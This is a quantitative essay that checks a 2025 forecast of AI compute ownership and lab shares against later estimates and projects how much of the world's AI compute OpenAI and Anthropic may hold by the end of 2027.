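| Anthropic | 4% | 11% | Rents, mainly from Amazon |
| xAI | 2% | 12% | Uses all the chips it owns |
| Google's AGI development | 6% | 16% | 30% of Google's compute, rising to 90% |
| Meta's AGI development | 4% | 6% | 30% of Meta's compute, rising to 80% |
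| China's AGI development | 2% or 3% | 12% | 20% or 40% of China's compute, rising to 90% |
| Rest of Google | 15% | 2% | Remainder |
| Rest of Meta | 9% | 2% | Remainder |
| Rest of China | 11% | 1% | Remainder |
| Rest of the US | 23% | 11% | Larger users crowd it out |
| Rest of the world | 18% | 11% | Larger users crowd it out |
| Total | 100% | 104% | |

Dean assumed that OpenAI would be the leading lab in 2027 and therefore gave it the largest share. Neither OpenAI's 20% nor Anthropic's 11% comes from a calculation, but their suppliers would own enough chips to provide these shares. If OpenAI is the lab that builds its own data centres, it would own 6% and have to rent another 14%, which is a little over three-quarters of what Microsoft would own. Anthropic would need about 60% of Amazon's compute.

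Google's lab more than doubles its share even though Google's own share shrinks, so the whole increase comes from the assumption that Google moves its chips to AGI work. The same is true of Meta and China. If all three devoted the same fraction of their compute to AGI work in 2027 as in 2024 (20% for China), their AGI efforts would use about 11% of the world's compute instead of 34%. The difference accounts for 23 of the 53 percentage points that the six efforts gain in combined share.

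A 90% share is extreme for Google. It would leave 1.8 million H100e for everything else, including advertising, maps and the customers who rent Google's chips. Those uses already took about 1.85 million H100e at the end of 2025, when Epoch AI thinks DeepMind was using slightly under half of Google's compute. They couldn't grow at all for two years, while Dean expected Google's total to more than quadruple. Google could do this if AGI research became far more valuable than its other business, but nothing in the 2024 data suggests it.

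### Do the user shares add up?

The listed shares for 2027 add up to 99%, but they leave out the parts of Google, Meta and China that aren't working on AGI. Including those brings the total to about 104%. Most of the excess comes from xAI, because the forecast has xAI using 12% of the world's compute while owning 9%. Dean wrote that xAI would use all its own chips, and didn't mention any rentals. Reducing its usage to 9% would bring the total to 101%, which rounding could explain. Raising its ownership to 12% instead would bring the owners' total to 103%.

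Dean's figures for Meta have a smaller inconsistency. He gave Meta 9% of 100 million H100e, or 9 million, but also wrote that its compute would grow to 7.5 million. He seems to have used the lower number for the lab, since the lab's 6 million is 80% of 7.5 million, while 80% of 9 million is 7.2 million.

China's numbers are the least consistent. Dean put the AGI fraction of its 2024 compute at 20% in one place and 40% in another. Only the 20% figure roughly matches the 2–3% in his projections, because 40% of China's 14% share would be almost 6%. Starting from there, China's AGI effort would only double its share by 2027 instead of quadrupling it.

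China's 2027 total of 13% doesn't follow from the owners' shares either. If China still used half of the rest of the world's chips, it would have 8% + 2.5%, or 10.5%. Dean expected other Chinese buyers to keep smuggling in chips, which could make up the difference, but he didn't say which owners' shares include those chips. Using 10.5% would lower the estimate for China's AGI effort from 12% of the world's compute to about 9.5%.

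None of these errors changes the general picture, but they limit how much we can conclude from small differences. For example, Dean's ranking has xAI just ahead of Anthropic, but correcting xAI's share to 9% puts Anthropic ahead.

### China's single project

The forecast for China depends on politics as well as chips. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes a Chinese government that begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, when China has about 12% of the world's compute. By then, almost half of that compute is devoted to one national effort, which also receives most new chips. By August 2027 the effort has 10% of the world's compute and the leading US lab has 20%. In the scenario, the US government considers seizing other companies' data centres to raise the leading lab's share to 50%. In Dean's projection, the four other US labs together use 45% of the world's compute, so the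 government would have to take two-thirds of their compute.

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a follow-up that uses rounder numbers, explains why the team expected China's total share to stay flat. It puts the United States at 75% of advanced AI chips in 2024, China at 15% and everyone else at 10%. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as US companies, and export controls made their compute about 60% more expensive. If US companies paid the price that China would have paid without controls, they were adding 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese companies (4 × 1.6). At that rate, China's share would slowly fall from 15% towards 12%, assuming the rest of the world kept its 10%. That is close to flat, and also close to Dean's own figure.

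The 90% share of China's compute that goes to one project is a separate guess. Dean described his ownership and usage projections as "relatively informed and independent of the AI 2027 scenario", but the 90% share makes most sense if China nationalises its AI research, as it does in the scenario. The projection for the lab that designs its own chips also depends partly on the scenario, because Dean expected AI to help with the design in 2027. *AI 2027* states that its forecast through 2026 is much better grounded than what comes after. The shares of compute become less grounded a year earlier, after 2025, because Dean took the 2025 purchases from company budgets and chose the later shares himself.

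### How the leading lab gets to 20%

Dean's headline result is that the leading lab's compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year:

growth in the leader's compute = growth in the world's stock × growth in the leader's share = 2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4

Over three years this comes to almost 40-fold, about 11-fold from the larger stock and 3.4-fold from the larger share.

Dean gives two growth rates for the share, 1.5-fold and 1.4-fold a year, but going from 5% to 20% in three years takes almost 1.6-fold a year. Rounding explains part of the difference, because OpenAI's 460,000 H100e were 5.4% of the total. Starting from 5.4%, the share would reach 15% at the end of 2027 with 1.4-fold annual growth and 18% with 1.5-fold. The 20% is the top of the 15–20% range that Dean's summary gives for the largest two or three labs.

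The share also rises unevenly. These are the leader's shares during the periods when Dean expected it to be training new models:

| Period | World compute (H100e) | Leader's share | Leader's compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 – May 2025 | 10M | 6% | 0.6M |
| July 2025 – February 2026 | 18M | 9% | 1.6M |
| April 2026 – March 2027 | 38M | 14% | 5.3M |
| March – August 2027 | 60M | 16% | 9.6M |
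| August – December 2027 | 80M | 18% | 14.4M |

In the scenario, the leader gains the most between 2025 and 2026, before AI begins to speed up research dramatically. Readers can therefore test this part of the forecast without waiting to see whether the rest of *AI 2027* comes true.

The leading lab's share can't keep growing indefinitely, because a 20% share that grew 1.5-fold a year would reach all the world's compute after four years. Dean, commenting on a forum as romeo, described the growth in share as a one-time gain. Once it ends, the leader's compute can grow only as fast as the world's.

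### Who pays for it?

The leader would also need money to grow. Dean projected that its revenue would rise from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027. Two of his tables give different figures for its projected compute spending in 2027, $100 billion and $120 billion.

A critique published the same month, *Comments on “AI 2027”*, calls this implausible because OpenAI itself didn't expect to pass $125 billion in revenue until 2029. The critique also argues that the forecast gives the leader control of about $400 billion of capital investment by 2027, and that investors wouldn't put up so much for part of a company that had never made a profit. It argues that Google is better placed, and the likely winner if AI progress hasn't taken off by 2029, but predicts that even Google would have to borrow heavily or sell shares to keep up the spending.

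The $400 billion is about right for the chips, since 20 million H100e would cost $300–400 billion at Dean's prices for 2026 and 2027. But in his forecast the lab buys only 6 million H100e itself, for $90 billion, and its cloud suppliers buy the rest. The lab therefore needs to convince Microsoft and others that it can pay rent for several years, which is easier than raising the whole sum from investors. One of the AI 2027 forecasters replied that if AGI seemed close in 2027, revenue would rise and investment would continue, though perhaps more slowly.

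Money doesn't seem to have limited the leader so far. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than the $30–40 billion in Dean's tables. Prices are a bigger problem for the forecast. Renting an average of 10.75 million H100e through 2027 for $120 billion would mean paying $1.27 an hour for each, about half the $2.47 that OpenAI paid in 2024 by Dean's figures. But rental prices rose sharply in 2026. If the price in 2027 were still $2.47 an hour, $120 billion would rent only about 5.5 million H100e.

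## How does that forecast compare with later estimates for 2024 to 2026?

Dean's forecast has been close for the world's total compute and for the leading lab's, but much less accurate for individual companies. Most of the later figures, including Epoch AI's for the labs, are also estimates, and some have wide 90% intervals.

| Date | | Dean, April 2025 | Later figure | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
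| End of 2024 | World stock (H100e) | 8.5M | 6.9M | – |
| | OpenAI | 460,000 | 386,000 | 276,000–485,000 |
| | Anthropic | 360,000 | 209,000 | 145,000–298,000 |
| | xAI | 200,000 | 203,000 | 171,000–237,000 |
| | Google's lab | 510,000 | 420,000 | 214,000–775,000 |
| | Meta's lab | 340,000 | 248,000 | 124,000–480,000 |
| During 2025 | Added by xAI | 1.3M | 0.4M | – |
| | Added by Google | 2.2M | 3.6M | – |
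| | Added by Meta | 1.6M | 1.5M | – |
| | Leading lab's compute cost | $12.5B or $16B | $16.3B (OpenAI, reported) | – |
| End of 2025 | World stock | 18M | 20M sold, 16M running | – |
| | Leading lab | 1.6M | 1.74M (OpenAI) | 1.25M–2.19M |
| During 2026 | Leading lab's compute cost | $30B or $40B | $50B (OpenAI, planned) | – |
| End of 2026 | World stock | 40M | 53M (extrapolated) | – |

Dean's figures for Google's and Meta's labs are 6% and 4% of 8.5 million, based on his rounded shares. He has two figures for each year's compute cost because two of his tables give different amounts.

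### The starting point

For the end of 2024, Dean's figure falls outside Epoch AI's interval only for Anthropic. That figure included a new cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips, equivalent to about 260,000 H100s. Without those chips, Anthropic would have had the equivalent of only about 100,000 H100s.

Amazon probably hadn't installed most of them by then. CharlesD's *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* (2024), a forecast posted on the forum LessWrong that December, quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying on the company's third-quarter earnings call that Trainium2 was "starting to ramp up in the next few weeks". CharlesD concluded that Amazon was unlikely to have a large supply in 2024.

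The gap for OpenAI may come from Dean's method of working from the lab's costs. His figure of 460,000 lies between Epoch AI's estimate based on power capacity and its estimate of 506,000 based on spending.

For Google and Meta, two differences between Dean's forecast and Epoch AI's estimates partly cancel. Dean thought Google owned about 1.8 million H100e and used 30% of them for AGI development. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned only 1.36 million and had 960,000 running, but that its lab used 44% of the running chips. Applying Dean's 30% to Epoch AI's estimates of running chips would give Google's lab about 290,000 H100e and Meta's about 170,000. Epoch AI's lab fractions for 2024 are largely guesses, so it isn't clear that Dean's 30% was wrong.

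Most of Dean's starting figures were too high, but his world total was too, so his shares are more accurate than his chip counts. He estimated OpenAI's share of the world's compute at 5.4%, compared with 5.6% in the later figures. For the five labs together, he estimated 22%, compared with 21%. The estimates agree partly because they share evidence. Dean took the owners' earlier holdings from Epoch AI's published ranges, and both relied on Omdia's estimates for 2024.

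### Did the errors in the world total cancel?

Dean's world total was too high at the end of 2024 and too low a year later, so he underestimated growth. His stock grows 2.1-fold in 2025, while Epoch AI's grew about 2.9-fold. Breaking the totals down by year shows where the differences are:

| H100e | Dean | Epoch AI's sales data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2023 | 4.0M | 1.6M | +2.4M |
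| Added in 2024 | 5.0M | 5.3M | −0.3M |
| Added in 2025 | 11.0M | 13.1M | −2.1M |
| Sum | 20.0M | 20.0M | 0 |

Dean's forecast has 2.4 million more old chips than Epoch AI's estimate and 2.4 million fewer new ones, so the errors cancel. His published total is 18 million, not 20 million, probably because he assumed that chips last about four years. The 2 million difference matches the number of chips he assumed existed before 2023. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips.

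The excess in old chips may not be an error, because Epoch AI's data start in 2022 and leave out several chip makers until 2024. It also matters less each year as the total grows. The shortfall in new chips is more serious for a forecast to 2027, because a growth rate that is too low causes larger errors over time.

There is less sign that errors cancelled out in the forecast for the leading lab. Dean expected it to use an average of 1 million H100e during 2025. OpenAI's average was 0.9 million if its compute grew at a steady rate between Epoch AI's two year-end estimates. The near-perfect match on cost is less impressive because it holds for only one of Dean's tables. The table with the 1 million average gives a cost of $12.5 billion, or $1.43 per H100e-hour, while OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion works out at about $2.07 per H100e-hour.

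### Why individual companies were further off

Dean based his 2025 figures for companies on their announced budgets, which predicted some companies' growth better than others'. Elon Musk's plans for xAI implied a gain of 1.3 million H100e, but Epoch AI estimates that the lab gained about 430,000, a third as many. The shortfall was partly a delay, since SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e by the middle of 2026, about half a year after the date for which Dean's figures imply 1.5 million.

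Google gained over 60% more compute than Dean expected. It had announced $75 billion of capital expenditure for 2025, but Epoch AI reports that it spent about $90 billion. Spending 20% more would raise Dean's forecast from 2.2 million H100e to only 2.6 million. The remaining 1 million H100e must come from cheaper compute or from Google spending a larger share of its budget on AI servers.

Cheaper compute is plausible because TPUs account for about 2.8 million of the 3.6 million H100e that Google added. Google paid about $12–13 billion for TPUs in 2025, or roughly $4,500 per H100e. Dean's estimate of $20,000 also includes the rest of the server and the networking, but Google's true cost could still be much lower.

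Microsoft and Amazon probably gained less compute than Dean expected. Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's sales imply that Microsoft bought about 1.4 million H100e in the first three quarters of 2025, so it would have needed another million in the last quarter to reach the 2.4 million Dean forecast. Amazon bought about 0.6 million from Nvidia in the same three quarters and had at most 0.9 million H100e of Trainium2 by early 2026. Dean had forecast that Amazon would gain 2.2 million.

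These errors largely cancel out when the companies are added together. Dean's figures imply that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta owned about 70% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Subtracting Oracle from Epoch AI's total for the five hyperscalers leaves at most 68% for the same four.

The total is easier to forecast than the shares because it depends on how many chips factories can make. When chips are scarce, any that xAI can't pay for or install will go to another buyer, which changes the shares but not the total.

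The forecast for the leading lab also had some room for error, because Dean only had to predict how much compute the largest user would have. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind, 1.58 million H100e, is even closer to his forecast of 1.6 million than its estimate for OpenAI is. Dean also had more information about OpenAI, the best-documented lab, than about its rivals.

Dean didn't give shares for each lab at the end of 2025, but his figures for 2024 and 2027 allow a rough test of how quickly compute is concentrating. He forecast that the combined share of the five US labs would rise from 22% to 65% over those three years. At a constant growth rate, it would have reached about 32% by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates add up to 31% of all chips sold by then, which almost exactly matches that pace. However, most of the forecast increase was still to come, and much of it depends on Google and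 Meta moving their chips to AGI work.

### The forecast for 2026

The world's compute is growing faster than Dean expected. Chip makers had sold about 33 million H100e by mid-2026, while steady growth between Dean's year-end figures implies about 27 million. If additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total passed his end-of-2026 figure of 40 million around September.

OpenAI seems to be keeping up with Dean's forecast for the number of chips, but not for the share of the world's compute. He expected the leading lab to use about 5.3 million H100e on average between April 2026 and March 2027, or 14% of the world's compute. OpenAI will probably have 5 to 7 million at the end of 2026, but that would be only 9–13% of the extrapolated world total of 53 million, because the total has grown so much.

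If chips take one quarter to deploy, about 42 million H100e would be running at the end of 2026, and OpenAI's share of those would be 12–17%. But Dean's total counts chips produced, so OpenAI's share of chips sold is the closer comparison.

### What the categories missed

Dean assumed that xAI would use all the chips it owned. But under the June 2026 terms of Anthropic's lease, SpaceX's own lab kept less than two-thirds of the company's chips, and SpaceX has since agreed to rent out more. A forecast could therefore be right about how much compute SpaceX owns but far too high for how much its lab uses.

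His categories for Google have a similar problem. He divided all of the company's compute between AGI development and "Rest of Google", so the TPUs that Anthropic rents count as Google's own use. Epoch AI's central estimates suggest that at the end of 2025, Google Cloud used about 1.1 million H100e, or 7% of the compute running worldwide, for customers and services unrelated to DeepMind. Some of that compute belongs in Anthropic's share.

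Dean also put Oracle and CoreWeave in "Rest of the US", a group whose share he expected to halve by 2027 as larger buyers crowded it out. But both companies rent chips to the large buyers, so they benefited from the same demand. According to Epoch AI, Oracle's capital expenditure rose from about $11 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in the year to November 2025. In 2026, Nvidia's sales outside the hyperscalers have also grown faster than its sales to them.

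The forecast was more accurate about labs owning chips. Dean expected leading labs to begin building their own data centres in late 2026, and Anthropic has since ordered $21 billion of TPUs. When he projected the shares, he assumed OpenAI would be the leader.

### An earlier forecast

CharlesD made similar estimates four months before Dean, but only for the companies that own the chips. CharlesD started from Meta's announcement that it would have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s by the end of 2024. Estimates of Nvidia's revenue by customer suggested that Microsoft had 25–50% more, or 750,000 to 900,000. For Google, CharlesD assumed twice as much spending on TPUs as on Nvidia's chips and got 1 to 1.5 million. CharlesD cautioned that these ranges show where a plausible best guess might lie and aren't confidence intervals.

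CharlesD's estimate for Google was closer than Dean's 1.8 million to Epoch AI's later figure of 1.36 million. For Meta, Epoch AI estimates 829,000, about midway between CharlesD's 600,000 and Dean's 1.1 million. CharlesD's figure for Meta is lower than Epoch AI's almost entirely because it leaves out AMD chips, since Epoch AI puts Meta's Nvidia chips alone at 603,000 H100e. However, Epoch AI probably used some of the same evidence as CharlesD, who acknowledged the overlap with Epoch AI's earlier work and thanked Josh You of Epoch AI for comments on a draft.

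CharlesD's forecast for 2025 was too high. CharlesD predicted that Nvidia would sell 2 million Hoppers and 5 million Blackwells that year, or 13 million H100 equivalents (H100e), counting each Blackwell as 2.2 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's total sales across all years had reached just over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. Nvidia shipped Blackwells more slowly than CharlesD expected and had shipped only 3 million by October, not counting China.

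CharlesD also relied too much on Musk's plans, though less than Dean did. Musk had promised a cluster of 300,000 Blackwells by the summer of 2025. CharlesD allowed for "typical hyperbole" and guessed that xAI would have 200,000 to 400,000 by the end of the year, but it probably had about 140,000.

### The forecasters' own review

In February 2026, before Epoch AI had published its data on chip users, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on AI 2027's measurable predictions for 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. It judged compute growth to be "mostly on pace". Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about compute, so the overall estimate averages by category to keep compute from dominating. Counting every prediction equally would have raised the average pace to 75%.

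OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, which helps explain how it could afford the compute. The top US companies were zero to two months apart in the AI race, closer than the predicted three to nine.

Dean's compute forecasts held up well, with the possible exception of the largest training run. He expected the leading lab to finish a run about four times as large as its previous one by February 2026. The AI Futures Project thought, though it was very unsure, that no leading lab had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Dean underestimated the share of compute that OpenAI would use to serve users. He expected the leader to use about 30% for this in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half.

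In the review, the AI Futures Project also pushed back the date at which AI might rapidly improve itself. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to far surpassing human ability during 2027. The project moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 by extrapolating from the slower pace of 2025 and allowing for slower growth in compute and staff. By August 2026 the team had moved its estimates slightly earlier, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A delay of a year or more would give Google, Meta and China less reason to move 80–90% of their compute to AGI work by the end of 2027, as Dean's shares for that year require.

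## What share will OpenAI and Anthropic have by the end of 2027?

OpenAI and Anthropic were together using about 18% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. How much that share grows depends on how fast the two labs add compute relative to everyone else. Past growth rates, the labs' targets and outside forecasts imply shares ranging from about 20% to just over 40% at the end of 2027.

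### The growth-gap model

If a lab's compute and the world's compute both grow at steady rates,

share after t years = starting share × (lab growth ÷ world growth)^t

The change in a lab's share depends only on how fast its compute grows relative to the world's. A lab that triples its compute every year gains no share if the world's compute also triples every year.

In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI worked through a deliberately simple example in which two labs start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 a year. It doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years, which he rounds to 2.5, and reaches 20% × (4/3)^5 ≈ 84% after five years.

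After six years the formula gives 112%, which is impossible. The labs would be in trouble even before that, because there wouldn't be enough new chips. The part of each year's new compute that they need is

share of additions = share at the start of the year × (lab growth − 1) ÷ (world growth − 1)

With growth of 4 and 3, that is 1.5 times the share they already have:

| Year | Share of additions needed | Share of the stock at year-end |
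|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% |
| 3 | 53% | 47% |
| 4 | 71% | 63% |
| 5 | 95% | 84% |
| 6 | 126% | 112% |

The labs could grow a little more by taking over chips that other companies already use, as Anthropic did with SpaceX's Colossus 1. But by the sixth year their growth would have to slow, unless the world's compute grew faster.

Josh You argues that faster growth in the world's AI compute would be extremely expensive. Once the labs use most of that compute, they can keep quadrupling their own only if the world total also roughly quadruples every year. He estimates that capital spending on AI would then have to more than double annually, even with compute per dollar improving by what he puts at about 30% a year. (Since 4 ÷ 1.3 is about 3, spending might even have to triple.) If spending were perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled every year, it would reach $4 trillion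 in 2029. He thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

If spending stopped growing, AI progress wouldn't necessarily stop. The same annual budget would still add to the stock of compute, and labs could train new models with the compute they already had.

This limit hardly affects 2027, because the labs' share will still be well below the level at which they run out of new chips. The growth rates matter much more. Li found that the world's compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, less than the threefold growth in the example. If it keeps growing at that rate and the two labs quadruple their compute each year, their share will rise from 18% to 43% by the end of 2027. If the labs only triple their compute each year, their share will rise to 24%.

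### Patel's forecast

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic would control most of the world's usable compute by late 2028. He estimates that they are getting about 30% of the compute added worldwide in 2026 and will get 40–50% of that added in 2027.

Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts this year, 50 next year and about 70 in 2028. He didn't calculate the labs' share of the total for 2027, but we can do so by starting from the roughly 30 gigawatts that existed at the beginning of 2026:

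| | Added worldwide | The two labs' part | Labs' total at year-end | World total at year-end | Labs' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | – | 3.3 GW | 30 GW | 11% |
| 2026 | 30 GW | 30% | 12 GW | 60 GW | 21% |
| 2027 | 50 GW | 45% | 35 GW | 110 GW | 32% |

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic get 45% of the new compute in 2027, they will end the year with only 32% of the total, because the total still includes all the older chips.

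Newer chips narrow this gap because they do more work per watt. Patel puts the improvement at three to five times over the previous generation. If every chip added since the start of 2026 did three times as much per watt as the older ones, the labs' share at the end of 2027 would be 36%. At five times, it would be 37%. No improvement in chips could raise it above 39%, which is the labs' part of all the gigawatts added in 2026 and 2027. (The labs had 11% of the watts at the end of 2025 but 18% of the running H100e, partly because their chips were already newer than average.)

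Patel's prediction for late 2028 requires another big jump in the labs' share. To have half of the world's gigawatts by then, the labs would need 79% of the 70 gigawatts he expects the world to add in 2028. If chips added since the start of 2026 count three times as much per watt as older ones, the labs would need 68%. Patel said getting 70–80% of a year's new compute might be "a little difficult".

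### Why the labs can outbid other users

Patel expects the labs to gain share because they earn more from each chip than anyone else. Compute costs about $10–15 million per megawatt a year, and he says Anthropic's revenue has been as high as $50 million per megawatt. A lab with that margin can outbid a company that would barely break even at the same price.

His cost range agrees well with other evidence. A megawatt runs roughly 1,000 H100e, so $10–15 million a year is $1.14 to $1.71 per H100e-hour. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have paid between $1.20 and $1.80 in 2025.

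The $50 million figure makes sense only for chips that serve customers. In the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute, so it took in less than $2 for each dollar of compute. But less than a third of that compute served customers, so those chips brought in more than five times what they cost. Their margin has to pay for all the research and training.

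Bidding for a larger share will also raise the price of compute. Patel points out that anyone can rent chips at $10–15 million per megawatt, run a freely downloadable model on them and make a profit. He thinks the labs would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to get 70% of the world's compute. SpaceX is already charging prices in that range.

Patel still expects most compute to cost less than $20 million per megawatt at the end of 2027. A typical cloud company can't borrow the money to build a data centre until it has a customer, so it has to agree on a price in advance. SpaceX and Meta can afford to build first and then sell to the highest bidder.

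### Do the labs' targets fit the forecast?

If Patel is right, the labs will have about 35 gigawatts between them at the end of 2027. Their known targets add up to much less.

OpenAI's internal forecast is that it will have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, which Josh You takes to mean about 12. In the April 2026 investor memo that taekim described, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic would have 7 to 8 gigawatts at the end of 2027. Together, the two companies would have about 19 to 20 gigawatts.

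If OpenAI reaches 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, as some outside forecasters expect, and Anthropic reaches the 3 to 4 in OpenAI's memo, the two labs will have about 9 gigawatts together. They would then need to add only 10 or 11 gigawatts to reach the targets for the end of 2027. That is about 21% of the 50 gigawatts Patel expects the world to add that year, less than half the share he predicts for the two labs.

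The figure for Anthropic is probably too low, because Anthropic has signed many more contracts since April. It had signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts since October 2025, according to a count by The Information reported in *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026).

If Anthropic had all of that running by December 2027, on top of the 1.4 gigawatts it used at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had 12 gigawatts, the two labs would have about 28 gigawatts. They would have received 38% of the compute added in 2027, still below the bottom of Patel's range. Anthropic won't have all the contracted capacity by then, because the contracts provide it over several years.

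Patel's forecast can come true only if OpenAI exceeds its own target or Anthropic gets much more compute than its published contracts provide. That is possible, since Patel says he based his 2027 figure on deals the labs have already signed, and his firm may know of some that aren't public. He also counts the chips Amazon uses to run Claude for its own customers, but those are too few to explain the difference.

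### Contracts and running capacity

The labs have signed for far more compute than they can use today:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Running at the end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | About 1.4 GW |
| Running in the third quarter of 2026 | Not disclosed | About 2.4–2.9 GW |
| Signed or planned | 30 GW by 2030 | At least 14.8 GW signed since October 2025 |
| Compute spending in 2026 | $50 billion (planned) | About $29 billion |
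| Growth in compute spending | 3× a year | 4× a year |

The growth rates come from *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You (Epoch AI, November 2026). Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Many of OpenAI's largest projects won't provide much compute before 2028. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the largest in August. It appears to be the Ohio campus where, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026), OpenAI will install about 8 gigawatts of IT capacity in stages through 2032. A project in Georgia has a contract for 3.2 gigawatts of electricity, with deliveries between 2028 and 2032.

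Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that a third site will have 5.1 million H100e at the end of 2028, almost three times what OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025. OpenAI is still signing smaller deals. In November it agreed to rent 457 megawatts of AMD chips from the cloud company TensorWave over six years, according to Dina (2026) in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*.

Anthropic's largest contracts also run for many years. Amazon and Google account for 11 of its 14.8 gigawatts, which cost more than $300 billion over roughly ten years. Amazon's share is up to 5 gigawatts for more than $100 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Amazon aimed to have only 1 gigawatt of the new chips running by the end of 2026.

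Some contracts appear in more than one of the dollar totals in Anthropic's listing documents, so we can't add the totals together. At the end of June 2026, the company had promised to buy at least $265.6 billion of goods and services, up from $54.6 billion six months earlier. It had also signed $321.4 billion of leases due to start between then and 2028. Forlini puts Anthropic's total commitments at $542–567 billion. About a quarter of that is for compute that starts between 2028 and 2031, so that part can't affect the share in 2027.

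The documents also say that Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. If so, most of the compute Anthropic will use in December 2027 is already under contract or soon will be. Outsiders could estimate the total quite well if they knew the delivery dates, but the company has published few.

One project with a known schedule shows how slowly chips can come online after a large deal. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that lenders had committed $34.5 billion for a little over 1 gigawatt of TPUs, which they will pay out in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. They expect to have paid $24 billion by the summer of 2027. If the chips arrive in proportion to the money, about 70% will have been delivered by then, more than a year and a half after the announcement.

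### Can the labs pay for it?

If OpenAI's spending triples again in 2027 and Anthropic's quadruples, they will spend roughly $150 billion and $116 billion. Under Patel's forecast, they would use an average of about 24 gigawatts that year. They could afford that only if they paid no more than about $11 million per megawatt, near the bottom of his cost range. At $15 million, the same budget would pay for an average of about 18 gigawatts. If their capacity grew steadily from 12 gigawatts and averaged 18, they would have about 23 gigawatts at the end of the year, or 21% of the world total.

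OpenAI's plans allow for spending on this scale. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI expects to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting the $50 billion for 2026 leaves an average of about $200 billion a year for 2027 to 2030. But OpenAI expects its costs to exceed its income by $278 billion over the full five years, so it will need outside money.

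The labs' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). But this growth could slow, and the labs would still be bound by their compute contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its payments to cloud companies are fixed. Anthropic already made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026.

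Epoch AI still thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Lenders committed nearly $50 billion to Anthropic's building programme, much of it before the company's revenue rose sharply in early 2026. But Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the TPU loans if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Lenders provided only $4.5 billion of the TPU money without Broadcom's promise, and they charged 8.5% interest on it instead of 5.75%. The labs can probably keep borrowing on this scale as long as their suppliers are willing to share the risk.

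### What could hold the labs back?

Construction delays are likely, and their effect on the labs' share depends on whether other companies are delayed too. If half of all the compute in Patel's forecast for 2027 were delayed until 2028, the labs' share at the end of 2027 would fall only from 32% to 28%. If half of the labs' compute in that forecast were delayed and other companies got the chips, the labs' share would be 21%.

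Local opposition could cause delays of either kind. In the US elections of November 2026, candidates who want to restrict data centres won races in Texas, Georgia and Ohio, where OpenAI has large projects. According to Radar Digital, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives then discussed lowering their expectations for 2027. Two days later, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the expansion would go ahead, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). The company hasn't announced any cuts.

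Gioino (2026) argues in *The midterms didn't stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it* that building will continue but become more expensive. OpenAI has already promised to pay the full energy costs of its future campuses. The Ohio and Georgia projects deliver most of their capacity after 2027, so new restrictions there would matter more for Patel's prediction for 2028.

A shortage of chips would limit the world's total compute, and the labs' share would depend on who had ordered first or would pay the most. Anthropic should benefit from the growing supply of TPUs. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom's shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But the memory shortage could limit production in 2027. Patel expects suppliers at every stage to raise their prices if the labs keep earning so much, so the labs would get less compute for the same money.

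Competitors own much of the compute that the labs want to rent. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". Patel isn't sure that Google, Meta or Amazon would sell as much as the labs would need in 2028. If Google's or Meta's models improved enough to earn similar revenue per megawatt to the labs' models, that company would have less reason to rent out its chips.

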